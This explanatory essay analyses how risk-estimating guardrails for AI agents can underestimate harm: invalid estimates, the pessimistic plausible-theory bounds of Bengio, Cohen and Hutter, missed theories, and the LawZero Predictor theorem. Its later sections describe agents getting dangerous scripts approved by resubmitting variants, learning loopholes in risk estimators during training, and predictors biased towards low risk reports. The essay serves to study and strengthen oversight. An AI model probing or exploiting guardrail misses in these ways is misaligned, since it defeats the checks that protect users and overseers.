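Physicists have publicly cited probabilities this small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that the chance of such a figure being wrong is much larger than the figure itself.

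Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a guardrail reports a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the report is invalid, and in that case the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000. The invalid case alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, so the risk is at least 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the reported figure. Three billion simulations without a failure would not lower this minimum.

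An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations. In the shop, the theory could include a mistaken belief that the billing job waits, the model could be a test copy without the billing job, and the calculations could use a proposal that almost never reaches lost payments. Ord and colleagues cite the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example. It released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

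In the running example, the guardrail reports a risk of 1 in 100,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000 with probability f and otherwise matches the report. The average risk reaches the threshold of 1 in 10,000 when f is 1/11, or about 9%. If the guardrail makes this mistake for more than one in eleven actions like the migration, the shop should refuse them even though each reported risk is a tenth of the threshold.

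The 1% is itself a guess, though Ord and colleagues offer some evidence for its size. Studies of retractions suggest that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be withdrawn if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and retraction catches only some serious errors. A safety argument for an earlier American collider had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. That collider ran for five years before two researchers found a flaw in the argument, although their corrected figure was still tiny. None of this measures the error rate of an AI guardrail, which could be much higher or lower.

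*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that risk managers always have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. That seems right, and taking the report at face value means guessing that the chance of error is exactly zero, which is much less plausible than a rough estimate. But the argument doesn't tell a builder which chance of error to assume, so the table shows the floor for a range of guesses.

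| Chance that the estimate is invalid | Harm 1 in 10,000 if invalid | Harm 1 in 1,000 if invalid | Harm 1 in 100 if invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The guess matters for the shop, because the floor is below the threshold in six cases and at or above it in the other three. Every floor in the table is at least ten times too high for the company that needed a risk of at most 1 in 100 million per use, so the guess hardly matters there. The company could meet its target only if the chance of an invalid estimate or the harm that would follow were far smaller than any of these guesses, and more simulations would not show that.

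Ord and colleagues also consider the possibility that their own argument is wrong. If there were a 90% chance that a reported risk of 1 in a billion should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that it should be raised to 1 in a million, as they argue, the combined estimate would still be about 1 in 10 million.

If a builder added the same floor of 1 in 1,000 to the risk of every action, the guardrail would refuse even to read a file. The second term has to depend on the action, because reading a file would rarely do as much harm as losing payments, even if the guardrail's estimate were invalid. Ord and colleagues address a similar worry about dropping a pencil by arguing that, without a plausible way for the drop to cause a catastrophe, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one.

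Adding a second, independent estimate lowers the floor. If each estimate has a 1% chance of being invalid, both are invalid only once in 10,000 cases, and the earlier floor drops from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. The shop would not get this benefit by running a different sampler on the same test copy, because the two estimates would not be independent. If the copy has no billing job, both samplers will miss the lost payments, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable.

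## Taking the most pessimistic plausible theory

Clean simulations cannot correct a wrong theory about the billing job, and averaging over theories helps only in proportion to the weight given to the right one. A more cautious guardrail uses the pessimistic bound, the highest harm probability given by any theory that is still plausible.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If they vote on whether an action is dangerous, the others may outvote the member who is right. If they adopt the highest risk that any member reports, their estimate cannot be lower than the correct one. Real theories are not equally credible, so a guardrail also needs a rule for which ones to include.

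Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already designed an idealised agent around this principle. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their posterior probabilities sum to at least a chosen fraction β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, a person or policy that its designers already trust. Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody described that event to it.

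*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaced β with a different cut-off, α, for an agent that imitates a person. Bengio and colleagues use α in their guardrail paper from the 2025 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

### Which theories count as plausible

The rule sorts the theories from most to least probable. A theory belongs to the plausible set if

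its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all more probable theories)

If α is 1, the set contains only the most probable theory. Smaller values of α let in more theories.

Suppose the shop's agent wants to free disk space by deleting a folder of old invoices. Harm means the shop later needs an invoice that no longer exists. This would be less serious than losing payments, so the owner sets the threshold at 1 in 100. The guardrail has four theories. Under the copies theory, the shop has all the originals elsewhere. The reports theory is the same, except that a monthly report uses the folder. Under the mixed theory, the folder contains some originals, and under the originals theory, it contains nearly all of them.

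| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Largest α that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.6 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Reports | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| Mixed | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.082 |
| Originals | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

For the mixed theory, the last column is 0.08 / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.08). The posterior predictive is

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.08 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.051

which is five times the threshold, so a guardrail that averages refuses the deletion. The pessimistic bound is 0.9 if α is 0.01 and 0.4 if α is 0.05, so the guardrail refuses in these cases too. If α is 0.1, the bound is only 0.002 and the guardrail deletes the folder. A large α is therefore less cautious than averaging, because the average still counts the theories that the plausible set leaves out.

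The plausible set also depends on how finely the builder divides the theories. Suppose the waiting theory and the writing theory each have a posterior of 1/2, and α is 0.001. The writing theory is in the set, and the bound for the migration is 1 in 1,000. If the builder then replaces the writing theory with 1,000 variants, one for each possible starting time of the billing job, each variant has a posterior of 0.0005. That is slightly below the cut-off, so all the variants drop out and the bound falls to 1 in 100,000, although the probability that the job writes is still one half. Cohen and Hutter's rule with β = 95% would keep about 900 of the variants.

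### The guarantee when observations are independent

Bengio and colleagues prove three bounds on the true probability of harm. Proposition 3.3 covers the easiest case, in which the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its harm probability, picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm probability. After some finite number of observations, the harm probability it uses is never below the true one.

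The proof relies on the fact that, with enough independent data, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior of all. Write τ* for the true theory and τ̃ for the one that the guardrail picks. Then

posterior(τ*) × harm(τ̃) ≥ posterior(τ̃) × harm(τ̃) ≥ posterior(τ*) × harm(τ*)

The left inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the right one because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by the posterior of τ* gives the result.

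For the invoice folder, the largest product is 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032, so the guardrail picks the mixed theory and reports 0.4. If the originals theory is true, 0.4 is less than half the real risk. The proposition allows this underestimate because the originals theory is not yet the most probable. It also does not state how many observations are needed, so a builder cannot tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

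It can take many observations to strongly favor the true theory over a rival. Each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against the rival by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Suppose a certain warning has a 1% chance of appearing each night under the true theory and a 2% chance under the rival. Starting from even odds, it takes about 1,500 nights on average for the odds to reach 100 to 1 in favor of the true theory. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it has already done.

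### The guarantee for any sequence of observations

The other two bounds drop the assumption of independence. They rest on a fact about W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

new W = W × P_avg(z) / P_true(z)

where P_true(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and P_avg(z) is the average over all theories, weighted by posterior. If the true theory is generating the data, z turns up with probability P_true(z), which cancels the denominator:

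average new W = Σ P_true(z) × W × P_avg(z) / P_true(z) = W × Σ P_avg(z) ≤ W

The sum covers only observations that are possible under the true theory, so it is at most 1. W therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

The shop's logs provide a numerical example. Suppose the writing theory is true and has a prior of 1/2, so W starts at 2. With probability 1/2, the first log shows no write, the theory's posterior falls to 1/3, and W rises to 3. Otherwise, the log shows a write, which refutes the waiting theory, and W falls to 1. The average value of W after the first log is therefore 2, the same as its starting value.

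By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, a positive quantity like this has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share. If the price had more than a δ chance of multiplying by 1/δ, an investor could expect a profit by buying the share and selling when it did, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. W starts at 1 divided by the true theory's prior. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

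Proposition 4.3 uses this directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most

the largest value of (posterior × harm probability) over all theories, divided by (δ × prior of the true theory)

The comparison includes the true theory, whose posterior is at least δ times its prior. The entry for the true theory is therefore at least the probability of harm under that theory.

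This bound is usually too loose to use. For the invoice folder, with δ at 5% and a prior of 1/4 on the true theory, the bound is 0.032 / 0.0125, or about 2.6, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the shop's migration after two clean logs, it is 0.008, eight times the risk under the writing theory. Even if the migration's risk were 1 in 100,000 under both theories, the bound would be about 3 in 10,000 and the guardrail would refuse.

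Proposition 4.5 gives the pessimistic bound. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true harm probability is at most the highest one assigned by any theory in the plausible set. The proof uses the fact that, under this condition, the posterior of the true theory stays above α with probability at least 1 − δ. The sum in the plausibility rule never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. When the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability there is at least the true one.

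The guarantee covers all actions and times at once, so a guardrail can check thousands of actions against the plausible set and the chance that the true theory is ever excluded from the set is still at most δ. The 95% limits from clean simulations are weaker in this respect, because each new batch has its own 5% chance of error.

Suppose the shop sets α at 0.01, and its engineers collect logs by running migrations by hand. The writing theory has a prior of 1/2, so if it is true, it should stay in the plausible set with a probability of about 98%. It drops out only if the first seven logs show no writes, which brings its posterior down to 1/129. The chance of that is 1 in 128, or 0.8%, well below the 2% that the guarantee allows. A guardrail that averaged over the theories would approve the migration after only four clean logs, and the chance of getting those is 6% if the writing theory is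 true. The extra caution adds little work in this example, because the shop has to collect only three more logs before the guardrail approves if the waiting theory is true.

The limit on the posterior can't be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under a rival theory, and both theories predict the same data after that. If that first observation occurs, the posterior of the true theory drops to about δ times its prior (for a small prior) and stays there.

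### Choosing α and including the true theory

The condition in Proposition 4.5 depends on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that prior and admit that designers will have to estimate it. Their agent imitates a person. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and with the leftover probability, it asks the person what to do. In a toy example, the agent chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, using about half a million models of how an employee chose them. With α set at 10⁻¹⁴, the agent asked for help about 490 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client left.

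The condition is much harder to meet with a realistic set of theories. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory's description, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰, and a 99% guarantee needs α below about 10⁻³². With α that small, the guardrail has to include a huge number of far-fetched theories. Cohen and Hutter suggest a partial remedy for the same problem in their agent. The agent first collects data while the mentor makes the decisions, and the posterior at the end of that period becomes the new prior, which can give the true theory much more weight.

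If the true theory has a prior of zero, its posterior stays at zero whatever the data, so no value of α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two theories, which put the probability of heads at p and 1 − p. If p is 60%, the posterior of the 60% theory is 98% when heads is ten ahead of tails and 2% when tails is ten ahead. The lead keeps shifting in both directions, so the posterior never settles, and each wrong theory looks nearly certain from time to time.

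The shop could easily have this problem, for example if the billing job waits on ordinary nights but writes on the last night of the month. Neither of the guardrail's theories describes a job that does both. If the logs all come from ordinary nights, the guardrail assigns almost all its probability to the theory that the job waits, drops the writing theory after seven logs and approves a migration on the last night of the month.

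Cohen and Hutter avoid leaving out the true theory, in principle, by including every model that a computer could simulate, but this makes their agent impossible to run in general. With independent data, the posterior will usually settle on the theories closest to the truth, even if the true one is missing. But closeness here depends on how well the theories predict the observations, and a theory can predict them well while being badly wrong about a harm that has never occurred. Bengio and colleagues list avoiding the assumption that the set contains the true theory as an open problem. They would like bounds that need only partial theories, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

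### The exploding game

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds in the ten-action game described earlier. An action's average reward is the number of its features that match a 1 in the hidden string, and the actual reward varies around that average. The game explodes if the reward exceeds a limit, which they set at the best action's average reward in a typical game. The actions with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. The agent prefers actions with a high expected reward, and the guardrail removes any whose estimated risk is above C. If it removes all ten, the game ends.

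With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Raising α increased the reward up to a point, but when C was 0.1 and α was high, so many games ended early that the reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. This happened even with larger values of C, because the bound tended to overestimate the risk. With α in between, the guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the opposite. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the one with a low α, although the game violates that proposition's assumptions.

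A guardrail with access to the hidden string allowed almost no explosions when the threshold C was small, but many when C was 0.1. At 0.1, even exact probabilities allow an agent to take risks that add up over 25 turns.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the pessimistic bound was at least as high as the true risk, in 10,000 games where the agent chose at random and nothing stopped it. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α / prior. There are 1,024 possible strings with equal priors, so the guaranteed frequency is about 90% when α is 0.0001 and falls to zero when α is above about 0.001. The measured frequency was far above the guarantee for larger values of α.

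For actions with a true risk of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk, so the bound held often overall only because of the less dangerous actions. An auditor who measures only how often the bound holds across all actions could therefore approve a guardrail that fails on the more dangerous ones. The experiment also favours the method, because the true theory was always among the candidates.

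### Theories that the sampler never finds

A real guardrail has to find its theories first. Suppose its sampler finds the "copies" and "reports" theories for the invoice folder but misses the "mixed" and "originals" theories. The posteriors of the two theories it found become 2/3 and 1/3.

| Estimate | All four theories | Only copies and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.051 | 0.0013 |
| Pessimistic bound, α = 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
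| Pessimistic bound, α = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Pessimistic bound, α = 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Pessimistic bound, α = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.002 |

Both methods now approve the deletion, and a smaller α does not help. For any α up to 1/3, the pessimistic bound is 0.002.

If the sampler misses a theory, the highest harm probability it finds can be too low but not too high, whereas the average can err in either direction. For example, missing the copies theory raises the average from 0.051 to 0.13, because the dangerous theories then have a larger share of the weight.

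If the sampler misses a probable theory, the bound can rise because of the cut-off rule. The guardrail overestimates the posteriors of the remaining theories and may include one in the plausible set that should be excluded. Without the copies theory, for example, the mixed theory enters the plausible set at α = 0.1 and the bound rises from 0.002 to 0.4. The bound still can't exceed 0.9, the highest harm probability of any theory. A builder should not count on this error to raise the bound, because a sampler is much more likely to miss improbable theories.

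Suppose the sampler draws ten theories at random according to their posteriors. It draws neither dangerous theory 35% of the time and misses the originals theory 82% of the time. Over many runs, the average harm probability of the ten draws is correct, at 0.051, but the highest harm probability among them averages only 0.35, although the true maximum is 0.9. A 95% chance of drawing the originals theory requires about 150 draws. For a theory with a posterior of 1 in a million, it requires about 3 million.

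This is probably why Bengio and colleagues write that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A rough sample of theories is enough for a decent average, but to build the plausible set the guardrail must find every theory above the cut-off. The set is limited in size because each additional theory multiplies the running total of posteriors by at least 1 / (1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. If the top theory has a posterior of 0.6 and α is 0.01, the set contains at most 51 theories. The difficulty is finding them among an astronomical number of candidates.

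In their paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues compare the search to a visually impaired person who has an altimeter and wants to find every mountain in the world. The person can use the mountains already found to guess where others may be. But unless the person visits every spot, "there is never any guarantee that they will find all of them". Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all the theories that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss a known one. For the shop, this would mean asking the engineers what they think the billing job does.

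A guardrail could also search directly for a pessimistic theory, just as failure search looks for harmful outcomes. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling theories with a gradually lowered "temperature", a standard optimisation technique that concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring candidates. A theory found this way can justify a refusal if it is plausible enough, but a failed search doesn't justify an approval, for the same reasons as in failure search.

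Bengio and colleagues propose making these calculations fast enough to run before each action by training a neural network in advance to sample theories or estimate probabilities, a method called amortised inference. They report that researchers have so far tried such methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions. The network also makes its own errors, which an agent might learn to exploit.

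### Averaging or taking the worst case

The same group of researchers has argued for both methods. The committee example favours the worst case. The Scientist AI paper recommends averaging, mainly because ordinary training can settle on one explanation when another fits the data just as well. If two explanations are equally good and only one predicts harm, the system should report the average probability of harm instead of picking one arbitrarily. But in the same paper, the guardrail may also raise a warning if the action would lead to harm under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The 2026 design compares an average with a threshold, since the Predictor approximates the posterior predictive, and Bengio and colleagues state its safety theorem relative to the posterior and not to the unknown truth. (That paper also uses the letter α, but for the threshold.)

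Averaging gives a risk-neutral owner the right decision if the posteriors are right. The pessimistic bound doesn't depend on how improbable a theory is once it is in the set, so it is one of the upper bounds that Nichols and Zeckhauser objected to. Suppose a theory agrees with the waiting theory about everything so far but predicts that tonight's script will certainly destroy the payments table. If its posterior is 1 in a million, it adds 1 in a million to the average, and the shop can run the migration. But if α is 1 in 10 million, the theory is in the set, so the pessimistic bound is 1 and the guardrail refuses.

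More data of the usual kind won't rule out this theory, because it predicts the same logs as the waiting theory. Only running the new script could refute it, and the guardrail blocks the script. Bengio and colleagues call the lack of a limit on such overcaution their first open problem. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. In the shop, an engineer could run the script on a test copy, which would refute any theory that predicts the script will destroy the table in that copy.

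Cohen and Hutter's guarantee depends on theories like this one. For any event that has not happened yet, their proof imagines a model identical to the true one, except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Both models fit the data equally well until then, so the imagined one stays in the set and the agent avoids the event. But the agent avoids harmless new events as much as disasters, and the guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If the true model has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the imagined one is 1,000 times less probable, a 95% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter also mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which always assuming the worst outcome did more harm than good.

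The case for using the most pessimistic plausible theory is stronger when the posteriors are unreliable. According to the Scientist AI paper, limited computing power will lead the system to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Suppose this makes the likelihood of the two clean logs under the writing theory ten times too low. The theory's posterior falls from 20% to 2.4%, and the average risk of the migration falls from about 2 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100,000, so a guardrail that averages over theories approves the migration. If α is 0.01, the writing theory is still in the plausible set and the bound is still 1 in 1,000. The pessimistic bound uses the posteriors only to decide which theories to include, so a moderate error in them often makes no difference.

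Some theories also differ about harm while making the same predictions about everything else. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, H means that harm occurred under one theory and that someone recorded harm under the other. Suppose the shop detects lost payments by comparing the number of rows in the old and new tables. As long as this check works, both theories predict the same data and their relative weight doesn't change. A small enough α keeps both in the plausible set, so the guardrail can refuse a script that loses one payment and duplicates another, leaving the row count unchanged. A guardrail that averages the theories' predictions gives this danger only as much weight as the prior did.

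An exact average can be too low only by a limited factor, though. It is at least the true theory's posterior multiplied by that theory's harm probability, so it is too low by at most a factor of 1 divided by that posterior. After two clean logs, the writing theory has a posterior of 1/5, and the average is 4.8 times too low. A builder who is confident that the true theory has a posterior of at least 1% could use the average and divide the threshold by 100. That would be very cautious, but it would not require finding the worst theory. A less drastic option is to calculate both the average and the most pessimistic plausible theory's estimate, and refuse if either reaches the threshold, which removes the danger of an α that is too large.

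No combination of the average and the worst case can account for a theory that is missing from the sample. In the invoice example, both are below the threshold when the sample lacks the mixed and originals theories.

### When the sampling inside a theory is poor

In the examples so far, each theory's harm probability was given, but the guardrail has to estimate it by simulation for every theory in the plausible set.

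Suppose the set contains both of the shop's theories, and the guardrail uses the old proposal, which produces lost payments once in a million draws. Under the waiting theory, it correctly estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000. Under the writing theory, it gives the same estimate in 99% of runs. In those runs, the higher estimate is still 1 in 100,000, so the guardrail approves the migration. Making α smaller only adds theories whose estimates have the same gap.

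Noisy estimates can also make the maximum over the theories found too high. Suppose the set contains 51 theories, the true risk is 1 in 100,000 under all of them, and the guardrail draws 1,000 outcomes under each by ordinary sampling. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the 51,000 outcomes is harmful. The theory that produced it then gets an estimate of at least 1 in 1,000, and the guardrail refuses.

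A safer guardrail would use an upper limit on the probability of harm under each theory instead of an estimate. For a given action, the final figure would then be too low only if the set no longer contained the true theory or that theory's limit was too low, so the chance of error is at most δ plus 5%. But the guardrail would need 30,000 clean simulations under each of the 51 theories, or about 1.5 million in all, which would take about a month with three-minute migrations and 100 test copies. It would also be almost useless, because it would refuse an action after a single harmful outcome, and an action with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 15 of them in that many simulations.

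Approving an action takes much more work than refusing it. To refuse, the guardrail needs only one plausible theory with a risk above the threshold, so it can start with the theory that looks most dangerous and stop if that risk is high enough. To approve, it needs good coverage under every plausible theory, which probably means a separate failure search and proposal for each. The simulator must also represent what the theories disagree about, which a test copy without the billing job cannot do.

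## How an agent's choice of actions selects for underestimates

A guardrail approves an action when it estimates that the risk is low, so it has underestimated the risk of every dangerous action it approves. Underestimates are therefore more common among approved actions than among all the actions the agent proposes, even if the estimates for all proposed actions are right on average. With 100 plain draws, for example, the estimates for the shop's migration are right on average, but the estimate is zero in every run that ends in approval.

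Those low estimates arise by chance. An estimate can also be low because the agent chose the action for its low estimate, or because training gave the guardrail's predictor a tendency to report low risks. Running more simulations reduces chance errors but may not correct that tendency.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the agent writes several versions of the migration, the guardrail estimates the risk of each, and the shop runs the version with the lowest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the lowest one tends to be too low. It is never above the estimate for the version that is really safest, so on average it is at most that version's true risk. The version that the shop runs cannot be safer than the safest one. Therefore

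average of the lowest estimate ≤ true risk of the safest version ≤ average true risk of the chosen version

In 2006, Smith and Winkler described how decision-makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value on average get less value than they estimated, and named this effect the optimizer's curse.

The gap grows with the number of versions. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, 20 versions all have a true risk of 5 in 10,000, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A single version has about an 8% chance of being estimated below the threshold. The lowest of the 20 estimates is typically about 8.6 times too low, or 6 in 100,000, so the guardrail approves that version.

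### Proposing again after a refusal

This can happen even if the agent sees no scores, as long as it can make another proposal after a refusal. The system built by Chen and colleagues, for example, asks the agent for something safer. If each check independently misses the danger with probability m, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, the same formula as for repeated risks.

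The shop's guardrail has an m of about 5% if its search found only the full disk and 30% of its 10,000 draws are ordinary ones.

| Versions proposed | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

The agent could get a dangerous script approved without intending to, by rewriting it until one version passes, as a programmer rewrites code until its tests pass.

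An approval is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the agent made many attempts before it. Suppose one in five of the migrations the agent wants to run is dangerous, with a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and the others have a risk of 1 in 100,000. The guardrail reports 1 in 100,000 for everything it approves. If the agent has one attempt at each migration, about 1.2% of the approved migrations are dangerous, and their average risk is about 2 in 100,000. If it has 20 attempts, about 14% are dangerous and the average risk is 1.5 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this by combining each estimate with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. In the 20-attempt case, the builder would correct the reported 1 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 10,000 and refuse the migration.

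### Misses with a common cause

A guardrail's misses are often not independent across versions of a script. For example, if the test copy has no billing job, the guardrail misses lost payments in every version. The next table compares three guardrails that each miss 5% of dangerous migrations on the first attempt.

| How the misses arise | 1 version | 20 versions of the same migration |
|---|---|---|
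| Each check misses 5% of the time, independently | 5% | 64% |
| For half of the migrations each check misses 10% of the time, and for the other half never | 5% | 44% |
| For one migration in 20 every check misses, and for the others never | 5% | 5% |

An auditor who tests each dangerous migration once will measure 5% for all three. To tell them apart, the auditor has to submit several versions of the same migration and see how often the verdict changes.

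In the last row, the dangerous migration passes at the first attempt and will pass again every time the agent runs it, so extra checks won't catch it. The row looks the safest only because extra attempts don't help the agent.

Misses can also depend on how a script is written. Suppose the guardrail always misses the danger in one style of script out of 20 and always catches it in the others. An agent that makes 20 attempts, picking a style at random each time, has the same 64% chance of hitting the missed style. If it hits that style and keeps using it, its next 1,000 dangerous migrations will all pass, compared with about 50 if misses were independent and the agent tried each migration once.

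### Agents that learn where the estimates are low

An agent could reach that point through training. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". They consider this especially important if a neural network estimates the risk, because such networks are vulnerable to unusual inputs.

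Training gives an agent many more attempts. If the guardrail misses the danger in 1 version out of 10,000, an agent that makes 20 attempts has a 0.2% chance of finding a missed version, while one that makes 10,000 attempts during training has a 63% chance. If training rewards approved actions, the agent will learn to propose that version again.

Researchers have seen the same thing in agents that train inside a learned world model. In their paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues explain that a model trained in the usual way is sometimes overconfident, and that optimising a policy against it amplifies even rare errors. The policy then finds what they call "false treasures", which exist only in the model. They expect a model that considers several theories at once to be less vulnerable, but say this still needs research.

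In *World Models* (2018), an agent learned to play a video game, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, inside a neural network's simulation of it. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some runs. A later version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes policies that get a perfect score most of the time in the simulation but do worse than random play in the real game. This usually happens because the policy moves into situations far from the simulation's training data, where the simulation's predictions are wrong. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested nine configurations on a pendulum-balancing task. In some, the agent earned a high reward inside the model but almost none in the real environment.

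These experiments are small and old, and none of them included a guardrail. The agents maximised a reward in the simulation, whereas an agent that only receives approvals and refusals has less to learn from and would probably need more attempts. The experiments support the mechanism but don't show how often a current guardrail would fail.

For a similar reason, the pessimistic bound probably held more often in the exploding game than it would for an agent that prefers high rewards. The agent in the game chose its actions at random, whereas such an agent would choose the dangerous actions more often, and a bound with a large α usually underestimates their risk.

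### A predictor disposed to report low risks

A predictor may also report low risks because training gave it a goal that low reports help it achieve. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the result of the match. He can be right by predicting a defeat and playing badly. A predictor has a similar incentive to influence outcomes if its training rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions.

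LawZero's design forbids this with a requirement called consequence-invariance. Training may compare the Predictor's answers with the posterior given a fixed dataset, but may not reward or select a Predictor for the effects of deploying its answers.

The guardrail then refuses if releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least its threshold, α, compared with abstaining. Suppose the shop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing payments tonight without the migration, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if the script runs. The log-odds rise by about 4.6. If α is 2.3, which corresponds to a tenfold rise in the odds of harm, the guardrail refuses. It still refuses if the Predictor reports both risks ten times too low, because the increase is still about 4.6. A false approval requires the Predictor to underestimate the action's risk by a larger factor than the risk of abstaining, as it does when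 it overlooks the billing job.

#### The theorem

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a chosen limit compared with always abstaining. They judge that increase by the Bayesian posterior. Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

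The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. Both terms are defined using loss bands, which are groups of Predictors that are about equally far from the posterior according to the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictor's parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. If R_shell were 1 in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous Predictor at most once in a billion times. The bound holds because the dangerous share of every band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands is too.

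Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they consider require many wrong judgments that fit together. They describe a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. For each user, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve about 100 critical replies, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

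0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure depends on it, though. If all 10,000 judgments relied on one mistaken belief about what harms people, the share could be as high as 1%.

Independence between a guardrail's misses helps an agent that needs only one approval and hinders a plan that needs every approval. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful proposals passes is 64%, and the chance that all 20 pass is about 1 in 10²⁶. The argument from coordination covers only harms that need every approval.

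#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem follows easily once C_bad is finite, but it is useful only if the product is small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. Consequence-invariance removes any direct training pressure towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if dangerousness happened to correlate with something that affects training, such as gradient size. R_shell could also be larger than expected if the training objective barely penalises the harmful errors.

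The argument also requires the ideal posterior to be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee this, because many small increases in risk can add up. The argument also requires that training give real weight to questions about harm and that nobody has engineered the data or the prior to steer the result.

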